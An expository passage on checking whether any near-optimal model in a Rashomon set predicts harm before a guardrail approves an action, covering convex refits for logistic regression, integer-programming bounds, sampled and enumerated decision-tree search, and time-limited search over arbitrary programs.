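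Solvers can answer this question directly for some models with adjustable parameters. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) refit a model while requiring it to give a particular case at least a chosen risk. If the fit becomes too poor, no competitive model predicts a risk that high. For logistic regression this problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a false optimum.

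In one example with 400 data points, the best model estimates a case's risk at 9.3%, while another model estimates it at 40% and fits only about 0.01 nats per point worse. That is about 4 nats in total, a factor of 55 in likelihood, so the second model would survive elimination at δ = 0.01. A guardrail with a 10% limit would approve the case based on the best model's estimate but reject it after this check.

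Problems with yes-or-no choices are harder, but an integer programming solver keeps a proven bound on the best possible score while it searches. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) treats a solution as certifiably optimal when this bound meets the best score found. Elimination can stop earlier, as soon as the bound proves that every harmful theory is below the bar, but failing to find a better solution doesn't prove this.

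A sampled search can miss some theories. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) report in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that their fast approximate search regularly recovers almost all near-optimal trees. If it recovered 99.9% of a million such trees, it would still miss a thousand, and any of those might predict harm.

A search like this is still worth running first. One surviving harmful theory is enough to block the action, and anyone can verify it by computing its likelihood. Every other theory found raises the threshold used by the exact method that follows. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) offers an option between the two, a program that lists trees from best score to worst. If the list passes the required score without including a harmful tree, the check is complete. If the program reaches its maximum number of trees before then, the proof covers only trees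 that score better than the last one listed.

Arbitrary programs have no cut-offs to shift and no convex problem to solve, so the general way to get a proof is to run every program above the floor on the whole record. Some programs never finish, so the analyst also has to set a time limit and assume that the true theory finishes within it.
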